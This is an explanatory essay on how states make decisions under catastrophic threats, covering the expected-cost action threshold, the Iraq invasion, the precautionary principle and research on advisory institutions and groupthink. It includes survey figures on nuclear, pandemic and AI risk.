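# Decision quality of states facing catastrophic threats from advancing technology

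## The claim that larger worst cases call for better state decisions

A state decides under threat when its leaders must choose whether to mobilise an army, launch missiles, close a border or halt a technology before they can know how large the danger is. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have long studied such choices, mostly through wars and diplomatic crises. Technology has increased the losses that a mistake can cause. A government that misjudged its rivals in 1914 could lose an army, a province or a throne, whereas two nuclear powers that misjudge each other can lose most of their cities in a day. Engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may also make losses that large possible. The stakes of a decision are the loss that follows if it goes wrong, and its worst case is the largest such loss possible. A catastrophe is an event that kills a large share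 of a country's or the world's people, or does comparable lasting damage.

Some people conclude that states must learn to decide better, and that helping them do so is among the most useful things anyone could work on. Jess Whittlestone made this argument in *Improving institutional decision-making* (2017), written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want careers of large social benefit. She wrote that our institutions and ways of deciding "look pretty similar" to those that failed in the two world wars, while the worst cases they must guard against are "several orders of magnitude larger" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A later version, which circulates in Spanish as *La Epistémica y la Toma de Decisiones Institucional*, names nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, bioengineering and AI as the technologies of concern, and adds that wars, malicious actors or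 accidents could now kill billions of people.

Whittlestone's sentence contains two premises. The conclusion needs two more:

1. The institutions through which states decide have changed little since the world wars.
2. The worst cases have grown enormously.
3. People know how to raise the quality of decisions, or could find out, in the offices where it counts.
4. Raising it does more good than the same effort spent on arms control, limits on technology, defence, resilience or technical safety.

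Any of these can be false while the others hold, so each needs its own test, and each gets one below.

Whittlestone supported the first premise with a resemblance but no measurement, and only the history of how advice reaches leaders can settle it. The case also depends on this premise less than it seems to, because what matters is the gap between how well states decide and how well they could. The case can still stand if cabinets and general staffs have improved a great deal since 1914 but could do much better, though it fails if they haven't improved because a crisis leaves no room for anything better.

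Some experiments support the third premise. *La Epistémica* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting research identified ways to make predictions about world events more accurate and tested them in large randomised trials. It also reports that researchers wrote thousands of papers on scenario analysis, a technique of imagining several futures to curb overconfidence, before anyone published an experiment on whether it made predictions more accurate. That experiment, published in 2005, found that it didn't. Ministries won't necessarily adopt a technique that works in a trial, because they have to pay for the training now and the benefit comes later, if at all.

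The fourth premise is the least supported part of the original argument. A larger worst case raises the value of everything that might prevent it, including vaccine stockpiles and missile treaties, so it gives no reason to prefer better decisions in particular. The reason *La Epistémica* gives is that a government that judges well can deal with many dangers, including some that nobody has noticed yet. But it also concedes that a person who thinks one danger is far more urgent than the rest should probably work on that danger directly, and 80,000 Hours' current profile, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, recommends the field with less confidence than others.

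### What makes a decision good

Decision quality is how well a decision uses the available information, options and time to pursue the decider's aims, judged apart from luck. Moss, Clayton and Green, who write about institutional decisions for effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time), divide it into six parts. Deciders have to recognise which decision they face, know what they want, generate options, gather evidence that might change their minds, reason soundly from it, and carry out their choice. A weakness in one part can make the others less useful. For example, an excellent estimate of a rival's intentions is of little use if nobody has proposed any response except war.

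Because of luck, a good process (how someone reached a decision) can lead to a bad outcome (what followed from it), and a bad process can lead to a good outcome. Suppose engineers warn the mayors of two similar towns that the dam above each town has a one in five chance of failing overnight. The first mayor evacuates her town. The dam holds, but a bus full of evacuees skids off the road and four people die. The second mayor leaves the message unread, his dam also holds, and nobody is hurt. The first mayor decided well and the second decided badly, even though people died only in the first case.

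This makes it much harder to learn from experience when catastrophes are rare. A government that handles crises so badly that each one carries a 5% chance of nuclear war still has about a 60% chance of getting through ten crises without nuclear war (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). So the absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't by itself show that leaders have decided well. Judging that requires looking at how they reached their decisions.

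The definition takes the decider's aims as given, whereas Moss and colleagues also count it as an improvement when an institution's goals move closer to those of effective altruism. If aims are left out, even a ruler who wants a neighbour's province and takes it with few losses has decided well. Better decisions therefore prevent a catastrophe only where it would defeat the decider's own aims. A nuclear war would defeat almost anyone's aims, but a small risk that falls mostly on other countries might not.

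### False alarms, misses and calibration

A state can misjudge a possible threat in two ways. It can treat a threat as real when it is not (a false positive, or false alarm), or treat a real threat as absent (a false negative, or miss). Stalin's refusal to believe the warnings of a German invasion in June 1941 was a miss.

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was, on its stated grounds, a false positive. According to 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile*, the intelligence community called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers took this as near certainty, though the phrase could as easily mean 80% or 70%. They did not think through what would follow if the estimate was wrong. 80,000 Hours also mentions a rival account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped the intelligence. If so, a clearer number would probably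 have changed little, because the decision did not depend on the estimate.

With the same evidence, a state can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Better evidence, or a better reading of it, can reduce both at once.

Reading evidence well includes calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated things prove true. When a well-calibrated analyst gives things a 70% probability, about seven in ten of them happen. For most people, the share is much lower. Practice seems to help. According to *La Epistémica*, the consultancy Hubbard Decision Research trained more than 1,000 people and found 80% of them perfectly calibrated after five exercises. *La Epistémica* also points out that most such exercises use trivia questions. It is unclear whether the skill carries over to cabinet decisions.

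Calibration is also only part of good judgement. An analyst who gives a once-in-a-century disaster a 1% chance every year is well calibrated but never warns anyone. Nobody can check calibration against events that have never happened, and this problem affects most worst-case figures.

### How far the worst case has grown

Only the figures for past wars are counts, and even those are uncertain. Historians usually put deaths in the First World War at 15 to 22 million and in the Second at 50 to 85 million. The ranges are wide largely because civilians died of hunger and disease in places where nobody kept good records.

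The figures for nuclear war come from models. Bombs on cities start firestorms, which lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot dims the sun for years, so crops fail far from the fighting. A group of climate, crop and fishery modellers simulated six such wars, four of which appear below. The first three are between India and Pakistan. In the fourth, the United States and its allies fight Russia.

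| Weapons (explosive yield of each) | Soot, million tonnes | Deaths from the blasts | Deaths from famine within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (15 kilotonnes) | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 (50 kilotonnes) | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 500 (100 kilotonnes) | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 (100 kilotonnes) | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest of these wars would directly kill about half as many people as the Second World War did, as IFLScience's *Even if you survive nuclear war the famine will probably kill you* notes. Most of those who starved afterwards would live outside the two warring countries. The largest war would cut the calories from the world's main crops by around 90% three to four years later. The famine column depends on strong assumptions about people as well as weather, including that all international food trade stops and that each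 country diverts half of its livestock's grain to people.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the famine column. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, includes no modelling of its own. It concludes that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets. It also takes 2,000 warheads as a plausible large war, less than half the number in the table's last row. The main disagreement is over how high the soot would rise. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports broad agreement that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagreement about whether that much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the American weapons laboratories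 tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interests contribute to this split. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027. The number of deaths from the blasts doesn't depend on the soot, but it does depend on how many warheads hit cities.

We have much less evidence about engineered pandemics. Researchers can at least model natural ones, and Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate from simulations that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, with far fewer deaths in most years and far more in a few. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international body, warned of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The Week's *A world at risk* repeats this figure, which would match the death toll of the Second World War.

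Beyond this, the numbers are judgements. Brent, McKelvey and Matheny (2024), in *The New Bioweapons*, feared that an attack with a designed pathogen "might exceed" the toll of the Black Death, as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024). That toll could mean a number of deaths or a share of the population. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, perhaps 25 million people, while a third of everyone alive today is about 2.7 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* gives a range from researchers of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 for the chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity within a century, and this hundredfold spread mostly reflects how little is known. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, found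 strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase but little evidence for judging the risk of engineered ones.

Willis and colleagues found even thinner evidence on AI, with little data and little rigorous modelling, and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. Researchers' opinions, however, are plentiful. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and let them see one another's reasons between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss. This is a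 low threshold, since a single bad hurricane can cause a larger financial loss. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

Other surveys asked about something closer to the worst case. Forecasters in an earlier tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

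Political leaders disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is. In September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of a possible "gigantic disaster" at global level, while President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Trump said the United States already had guardrails in place, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*.

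"Several orders of magnitude" is too strong if it refers to deaths. The famine estimate for the largest nuclear war is roughly 60 to 110 times the toll of the Second World War, or about two orders of magnitude, and it depends on disputed estimates of soot. Extinction would kill today's population of some 8 billion, which is 100 to 160 times that toll and less than three orders of magnitude above the toll of the First World War. The phrase is accurate only if one also counts the people who would then never be born. 80,000 Hours tends to count them, and *La Epistémica* measures the gain from better decisions as a share of the expected value of the whole future. Someone who rejects that way of counting can still accept a weaker form of the second premise, that a large nuclear war could directly kill perhaps four to seven times as many people as the Second World War and that famine might multiply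 those deaths by ten or more.

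## How a larger worst case changes when a state should act

A larger worst case increases the damage a state could suffer by failing to act on a real threat. Whether the state should therefore act sooner and on weaker evidence depends on the harm and expense of acting.

Let p be the probability that a threat is real. F is the cost of a false positive, meaning the harm a state does by responding to a threat that isn't there. M is the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that a response would have prevented. A state that acts pays F if the threat is unreal, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. A state that waits pays M if the threat is real, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is cheaper on average when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

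p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which acting has a lower expected loss than waiting. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same rule in 1975 to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. Replacing B with M and H with F makes the two formulas identical.

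Suppose a government hears that a dangerous germ may have escaped from a laboratory abroad. Closing the border does 1 unit of harm if the rumour is false, and leaving it open does 9 if the rumour is true. The government should close the border if the probability that the rumour is true is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the germ is engineered and failing to act would do 900 units of harm, the threshold falls to 1/901, about 0.1%. A government that was right to wait at 5% should now act at 5%, and even at 0.5%. But suppose that closing the border wouldn't keep this germ out, and the only response that would work is to bomb the laboratory, which might start a war. F, the harm from acting on a false rumour, rises to 100, and the threshold returns to 100/(100 + 900), or 10%, even though the worst case is a hundred times larger than at the start.

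The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of M to F. Larger stakes therefore favour early action only when acting is much safer than waiting, and the technologies that raise M often raise F as well. If a mistaken missile launch would do as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold is 50%, however many lives are at stake. How far a sensor alarm should move p is a separate problem, discussed under nuclear warning.

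M also shrinks if the response might cause the loss. If bombing a laboratory that holds the germ has a 50% chance of releasing it, bombing saves only half of the 900 on average, and the threshold rises to 100/550, or 18%. If bombing is certain to release the germ, no probability is high enough to justify it.

States can often gather more information before deciding whether to act. Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor has a test available. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, between the two she tests first, and above the upper one she treats at once. The gap between the thresholds depends on how reliable and how risky the test is. For states, inspections and reconnaissance flights are such tests.

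### Acting on very small probabilities

With a threshold near 0.1%, a state should act on a 1 in 300 chance but not on a 1 in 3,000 chance, so its analysts have to tell the two apart. It is doubtful that anyone can do this for wars or terrorist attacks. Friedman writes in *War and Chance* that no known method reliably predicts the outbreak of wars, and that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective.

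A record of past forecasts would hardly help a state check whether a very small probability is accurate. Suppose an analyst gives each of 1,000 separate threats a 0.1% chance of being real, and none is. That would happen 37% of the time if she was right, and 74% of the time if the true chance was 0.03%. So even 1,000 cases would barely help distinguish the two probabilities, and a state may face only a handful of comparable decisions in a decade.

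Trial and error normally corrects such mistakes. A hospital can see deaths when it treats too few patients and side effects when it treats too many, and adjust. But if a state with a threshold of 0.1% responds to 1,000 threats that each have a 0.1% chance of being real, about 999 of the responses will be false alarms, even if every decision was right. Voters and ministers will see a long run of what looks like wasted effort and will probably want to respond less. Evidence that the state responds too little may come only once, from a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to act on it.

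A state doesn't always need a precise probability, though. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes "bounded uncertainty", in which analysts can say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%, but nothing more. Given that range, a state with a threshold of 0.1% should act, and one with a threshold of 10% should wait. If the threshold falls inside the range, however, the range doesn't settle whether to act. For example, 80,000 Hours puts the probability of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity within a century between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 (0.01% to 1%), a range that includes the 0.1% threshold.

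### Iraq in 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, the American government gave great attention to M and much less to p and F. The intelligence agencies wrote in *Key Judgments* (October 2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, unless stopped, would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. They had "high confidence" that Iraq had the chemical and biological weapons, according to *Explaining Uncertainties*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's later review. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq was running a comprehensive nuclear programme. It thought that some aluminium tubes most agencies took for centrifuge parts were more likely for artillery rockets.

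Iraqi weapons could hurt Americans at home only if Iraq used them there or gave them to someone who would. U.S. intelligence agencies had "low confidence" in their ability to judge when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons, or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version of their estimate left out the box with these confidence levels. In a letter to the Senate, the CIA (2002) released part of a closed hearing in which a senior intelligence official called the likelihood of Saddam starting such an attack in the foreseeable future "low". The official said the likelihood that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high" if the United States attacked first.

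So anyone who applies the formula here has to decide what a "real" threat means. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Iraq had the weapons, and a 1% chance that it would use them unprovoked against an American city if it had them. The probability of such an attack is 0.9%. Someone who multiplies the harm of a devastated city by 90% instead overstates the expected loss a hundredfold.

Vice President Dick Cheney had already proposed a rule for small probabilities. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials briefed him on Pakistani scientists who might be helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a PBS interview, *The One Percent Doctrine*. In his account, Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

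A threshold of 1% is sensible when a miss does about a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, use the example of an attack that would kill 500,000 people. A 1% chance of it amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, so a response that would kill fewer people than that is worth considering. But treating a 1% chance as a certainty ignores the probability, so even a response that would kill 400,000 people would seem worthwhile.

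The political scientists Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, call the invasion the paradigmatic application of Cheney's doctrine, although his remark was not about Iraq. In their account, American leaders compared the costs of war and deterrence. They expected to win easily, as in 1991, and thought that deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq would cost far more. They left North Korea alone, although it had a real nuclear programme, because its conventional forces could have inflicted heavy losses on the United States and its allies. This fits the formula, in which a higher F raises the threshold. David Lake, whom Debs and Monteiro were answering, blames bias and self-delusion, and argues that Washington did not get the best information about what the war would cost. The two accounts are compatible, because leaders can weigh F against M but make little effort to estimate F.

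Stern and Wiener's account of the estimates of F supports Lake on this point. Before the war, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that it would cost between $99 billion and $1.9 trillion over a decade. The administration avoided naming a figure but seemed to expect less than $100 billion, and an economic adviser apparently lost his job for publicly estimating $100 to $200 billion. Direct spending passed $150 billion in a little over two years. By the time American troops left in 2011, nearly 4,500 of them and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died.

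If the feared attack would have cost $10 trillion, Nordhaus's range of war costs alone puts the threshold anywhere from about 1% for a short, cheap war to 16% for a long, expensive one.

Other economists thought F might be negative. Davis and colleagues, whom Stern and Wiener also discuss, estimated that removing Saddam would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year. If so, the invasion was worthwhile even if Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. But the estimate assumed that what followed his rule would not kill people on a similar scale, which turned out to be badly wrong.

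The government also had a test available, because United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 after nearly four years away. The agencies thought that Iraq probably couldn't build a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it obtained the material abroad, in which case it might need a year or less. The case against waiting, which George Tenet (2002) gave in *Statement by DCI George Tenet, October 8, 2002*, was that Iraq would become more likely to use its weapons as its arsenal grew. That is a reason not to wait for years, but a weak one for refusing to wait a few more months.

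A test is useful only if some possible result would change what the state does. The inspections in Iraq could hardly have changed the decision, because American officials had put the burden of proof on Iraq. As Stern and Wiener point out, any weapons that Saddam disclosed would have raised suspicions of more, and a denial would have looked like stonewalling. When inspectors found nothing, the agencies did not change their assessment.

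After the war, American investigators concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed these weapons soon after 1991. Stern and Wiener accept that even a low probability of finding them could have justified a war that was likely to be cheap and safe, but they doubt that anyone in government had done the analysis. Without it, the decision would have been poor even if the weapons had been found.

The attacks of 11 September, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were a miss, and the cheapest responses to the warnings had a very small F. Intelligence analysts warned in a 1995 estimate that terrorists might use civil aircraft against landmarks such as the White House, and President Bush learned from a briefing in August 2001 that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike inside the United States. Stern and Wiener caution that these warnings competed with many others and look clearer in hindsight than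 they were. But locking cockpit doors would have cost little and made most hijackings harder, whichever warning was true. Aviation security was not a priority because nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986.

That miss probably contributed to the false alarm over Iraq. Stern and Wiener quote a British inquiry into the Iraq intelligence, which observed that the memory of past failures can lead agencies to overestimate the next threat. Analysts also have their own F and M. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, noted that an analyst who predicts the worst is a hero if it happens, and if it doesn't, everyone is too relieved to care that the analyst was wrong. This makes the analyst's personal threshold much lower than the country's.

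### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

The argument for invading Iraq resembled the precautionary principle, which environmentalists often invoke. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A writer in the London Review of Books (2004) read Tony Blair's case for the war as this principle applied to weapons. Stern and Wiener found the same parallel in the Bush administration's speeches. They also noticed that the administration favored precaution on Iraq but wanted proof before acting on the climate, while European Greens took the opposite position on both.

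Sunstein (2003) objects that people who invoke the principle usually suffer from "system neglect", meaning they look at the danger in front of them and overlook the precaution's effects elsewhere. In terms of the formula, they count M but leave out F. Since precautions can also cause serious harm, a rule against taking serious risks may forbid both acting and waiting.

Some defenders reply that the formula is useless when nobody knows p. The philosopher Jon Elster pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the number. In such cases defenders recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles of unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or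 gets you a slap on the wrist. Following John Rawls, he restricts the rule to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the worst outcome of the riskier option is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

Sunstein accepts that probabilities are sometimes unknowable, which many economists deny. He mainly objects that the second condition rarely holds. Eliminating every worst case from AI, for example, would mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. A society that followed maximin might also spend everything it had on one catastrophic hazard of unknown probability, and have nothing left for a terrible but less severe one with a 90% chance of happening. He adds that the defenders' favourite examples, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

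Maximin doesn't clearly support the Iraq war either. The worst case of waiting was that Iraq would help terrorists attack an American city. But the *Key Judgments* warned that Saddam might do this if he was desperate, as a last chance for revenge, and an invasion was the most likely way to make him desperate. Both options therefore had much the same worst case, so a follower of Gardiner could accept maximin and still reject the war.

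Defenders also argue that irreversible losses deserve extra weight, and Sunstein partly agrees. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends special precautions against catastrophes and, for irreversible harms that nobody can yet estimate, paying to keep open the option of preventing them later. This extra weight raises M and lowers the threshold. But deaths in a mistaken war are also irreversible, so F must get the same extra weight, and the ratio may barely change. It changes most when a miss would be irreversible and a false alarm would not, as when a state can choose between risking extinction and closing its borders for a month.

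In his 2024 essay, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He applies this to pandemics and AI, and accepts that people may then take too many precautions ("well, so be it"). This leaves little disagreement about cheap, reversible measures. The harder disputes are about precautions that could themselves cause a catastrophe, and settling them requires comparing how each response changes the total risk.

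## How advice reaches leaders in a crisis

A leader comparing the risks of acting and waiting needs facts that other people hold. Diplomats know how a rival government tends to react, officers know what their troops can do, and intelligence analysts know what the rival has done recently. The leader has to decide using only the information that reaches them.

The most important advice often doesn't reach leaders in a crisis. The political scientist Tyler Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, calculates that since the Second World War states have missed their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. He attributes many of these failures to miscalculation, meaning they started or escalated a conflict with wrong expectations of its costs or result. In several of his cases, somebody in the government had more accurate expectations. In 1961 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru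 began setting up Indian outposts on land that China also claimed, because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India couldn't hold them, and in 1962 China attacked and won within weeks. President Lyndon Johnson began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, although American war games had repeatedly indicated that bombing wouldn't stop the North from supporting the insurgency in the South. In 1999 Pakistani troops seized heights near Kargil, in the Indian-held part of Kashmir. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif expected no strong diplomatic reaction, though his own diplomats knew that other countries wouldn't tolerate it.

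These warnings, like those before 11 September, look clearer in hindsight, because in a large government someone will have predicted failure before almost any decision. The cases show that the information existed, but we can learn whether a better system would have picked it out only by comparing systems across many crises.

### Integrated, siloed and fragmented institutions

Jost compares national security institutions, his term for the rules that govern how diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials advise a leader. He asks whether information can reach the leader and whether agencies can share it with each other.

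In integrated institutions, the main agencies all sit on the bodies that advise the leader, and they see one another's reports. A general who tells the leader that a rival won't fight back can expect a diplomat to object. Officials also look harder for information when they know it may affect the decision.

In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader, but the agencies can't check one another's work. Pakistan in the 1990s had a cabinet committee where diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials could all brief the prime minister, but they had few ways to share information beforehand. As a result, Nawaz Sharif had no good way to test the army's advice on Kargil.

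In fragmented institutions, the leader decides largely without the agencies and so misses what officials know. Over time, officials also come to know less, because they have little reason to gather information that nobody will use.

China under Mao Zedong moved from the integrated type to the fragmented one, so the two can be compared under the same leader. In the spring of 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was preparing to attack the mainland. As Jost describes it in ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, officers and diplomats met and spoke candidly, although Mao had made clear that he took the threat seriously. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without the United States, whose consent he needed under a treaty. So the government mobilised troops in public and asked the Americans about the plan through their ambassador in Warsaw. President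 Kennedy personally approved the answer, which persuaded Mao that Washington was not behind the plan. Mao didn't attack, though he had used force in the Taiwan Strait twice in the 1950s. Asking in Warsaw took little effort and could change the decision, unlike the inspections in Iraq.

By 1969 Mao had cut most of these channels in the Cultural Revolution, his campaign against officials he thought insufficiently revolutionary. He feared a Soviet attack, so he had Chinese troops ambush a Soviet patrol on the border, expecting Moscow to back off. Some of his diplomats privately doubted that the threat was that severe, and Jost finds no sign in Soviet records that Moscow had been planning an attack before the ambush. The Soviet Union then escalated along the border and by autumn was making veiled nuclear threats. Historians still disagree about how serious those threats were.

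The comparison is imperfect. In 1962 Mao had just caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and that may have made him more cautious regardless of what his diplomats told him.

According to Jost, officials whom a leader has cut off try to find out what the leader believes and look for evidence that confirms it. If they can't find any, they write reports so bland that nobody can blame them later. A fully rational leader would know this, ignore the reports, and do no worse than someone deciding alone. But Jost doubts that people discount good news about themselves so thoroughly. If he is right, filtered advice can be worse than none, because it makes the leader more confident without adding any information.

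### Does a better process lead to better results?

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed in the early 1970s that many foreign policy disasters came from "groupthink". *Group think* uses the word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. His examples included the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But a search for bad meetings before known disasters will probably find some, even if the meetings didn't cause the disasters.

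Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tried something more systematic. They took 19 crises that American presidents handled between 1947 and 1973 and checked each for seven symptoms of a poor process:

- considering too few options
- considering too few goals
- not examining the risks of the favoured option
- not reconsidering rejected options
- searching poorly for information
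- reading information in a biased way
- making no plans in case the choice failed

Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected America's vital interests and the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse on both measures.

*Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) re-examined the same 19 crises to find where the symptoms of groupthink came from. Poor processes were more common where leaders had no tradition of impartiality, where groups had no methodical procedures, and where members overrated their own group, closed their minds or pressed one another to agree. Similarity among members and recent failure made no difference.

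Schafer and Crichlow (2002) then repeated the exercise on new cases in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, for which 21 experts rated the results of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. The group's structure and the way it handled information were both significantly related to the results, while stress and shortage of time mattered very little. *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2010) extended the work to 39 cases, including the invasion of Iraq, and again found that structure and process mattered. Of 11 features of the situation, such as the level of threat, only one was statistically significant, according to a review by the former diplomat Barry Fulton (2010).

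If this is right, leaders in these crises mostly had room to decide better, which answers one doubt about the case for better decisions, that a crisis may leave no such room. But these leaders usually had days or weeks, so the finding doesn't extend to decisions that a leader must make in minutes.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With 19 cases, a correlation has to be above about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so studies this small can detect only large effects and will often exaggerate them. The 2010 book examined 37 variables in 39 cases, so about two variables would pass the significance test by chance even if none mattered. Similar results from three partly overlapping sets of cases give the findings some support.

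A study of businesses found a much weaker link. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, questioned 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations about a crisis their team had recently faced. The correlation between a defective decision process and the team's performance, as rated by the team itself, was −0.21, which would account for about 4% of the variation between teams. With so few teams, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.2, so the result fits both no effect and a fairly strong one. How actively a team had sought help and cooperation from outside predicted success better (a correlation of 0.56). Some results that seem to come from the quality of a decision probably come from how well it was carried out.

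Individual cases also suggest that careful deliberation doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Philip Tetlock and colleagues, whose work Choi and Kim discuss, judged that American leaders deliberated carefully before two military rescue attempts, of the ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia in 1975 and of the hostages in Iran in 1980. Both turned out badly, as did the mayor's evacuation of her town below the dam.

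### What the Cuban missile crisis did to the evidence

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, later called the ExComm, who spent days arguing over air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. He chose the blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. The psychologist Irving Janis used these meetings as a model of how to decide well.

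In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, Welch (1989) tested the work of Herek and colleagues on the Cuban missile crisis, which he chose because it was the best documented of the 19 crises they had studied. He argued that new evidence showed their sources were incomplete, and that this cast doubt on their conclusions and their criteria for a good process. Researchers were only then getting access to records of what the advisers had said, including transcripts that Welch and Blight introduced to scholars in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Earlier writers had mostly relied on the participants and their admirers. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says the first accounts portrayed a heroic president making the Soviets back down.

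The process looks less impressive now. The New York Review of Books quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, admitting to "a failure of foresight" because nobody had planned for the possibility that Khrushchev would ignore American warnings and put missiles in Cuba. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research by Esser (1998), reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley divided the crisis into two decisions. The advisers first agreed very quickly that they needed a military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and only then debated carefully which one. Kennedy settled the crisis partly by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a promise he hid from most of the ExComm. When the advisers discussed invading Cuba, none of them knew that Soviet troops there had tactical nuclear weapons.

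Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied to Welch in the same issue, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Even if they were wrong about this crisis, recoding one case in 19 would probably not remove a strong pattern. I think the other 18 cases are a bigger worry. If the sources for the best-documented crisis were incomplete, those for the rest may be worse, and the errors may not be random. Writers tend to describe wise deliberation when a crisis ended well and to look for a foolish meeting when it ended in disaster. Researchers who rely on such accounts will find a correlation between good process and good outcomes even if process has no effect.

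### Jost's comparison of 152 countries

This problem affects Jost's data less, because he classifies the standing rules for advising a leader rather than judging how well people argued in a particular meeting. His data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions achieved their goals more often in the crises they started than other states did. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro, who reviewed Jost's book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025), writes that the design of the institutions also predicted success better than whether the state was a democracy.

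This correlation could have other explanations. Leaders choose their institutions, and a leader who feels safe enough to listen to everyone may also be under less pressure to take risks abroad. Mastro mentions that allies of the United States are more likely to have integrated institutions, so American support may account for some of their success.

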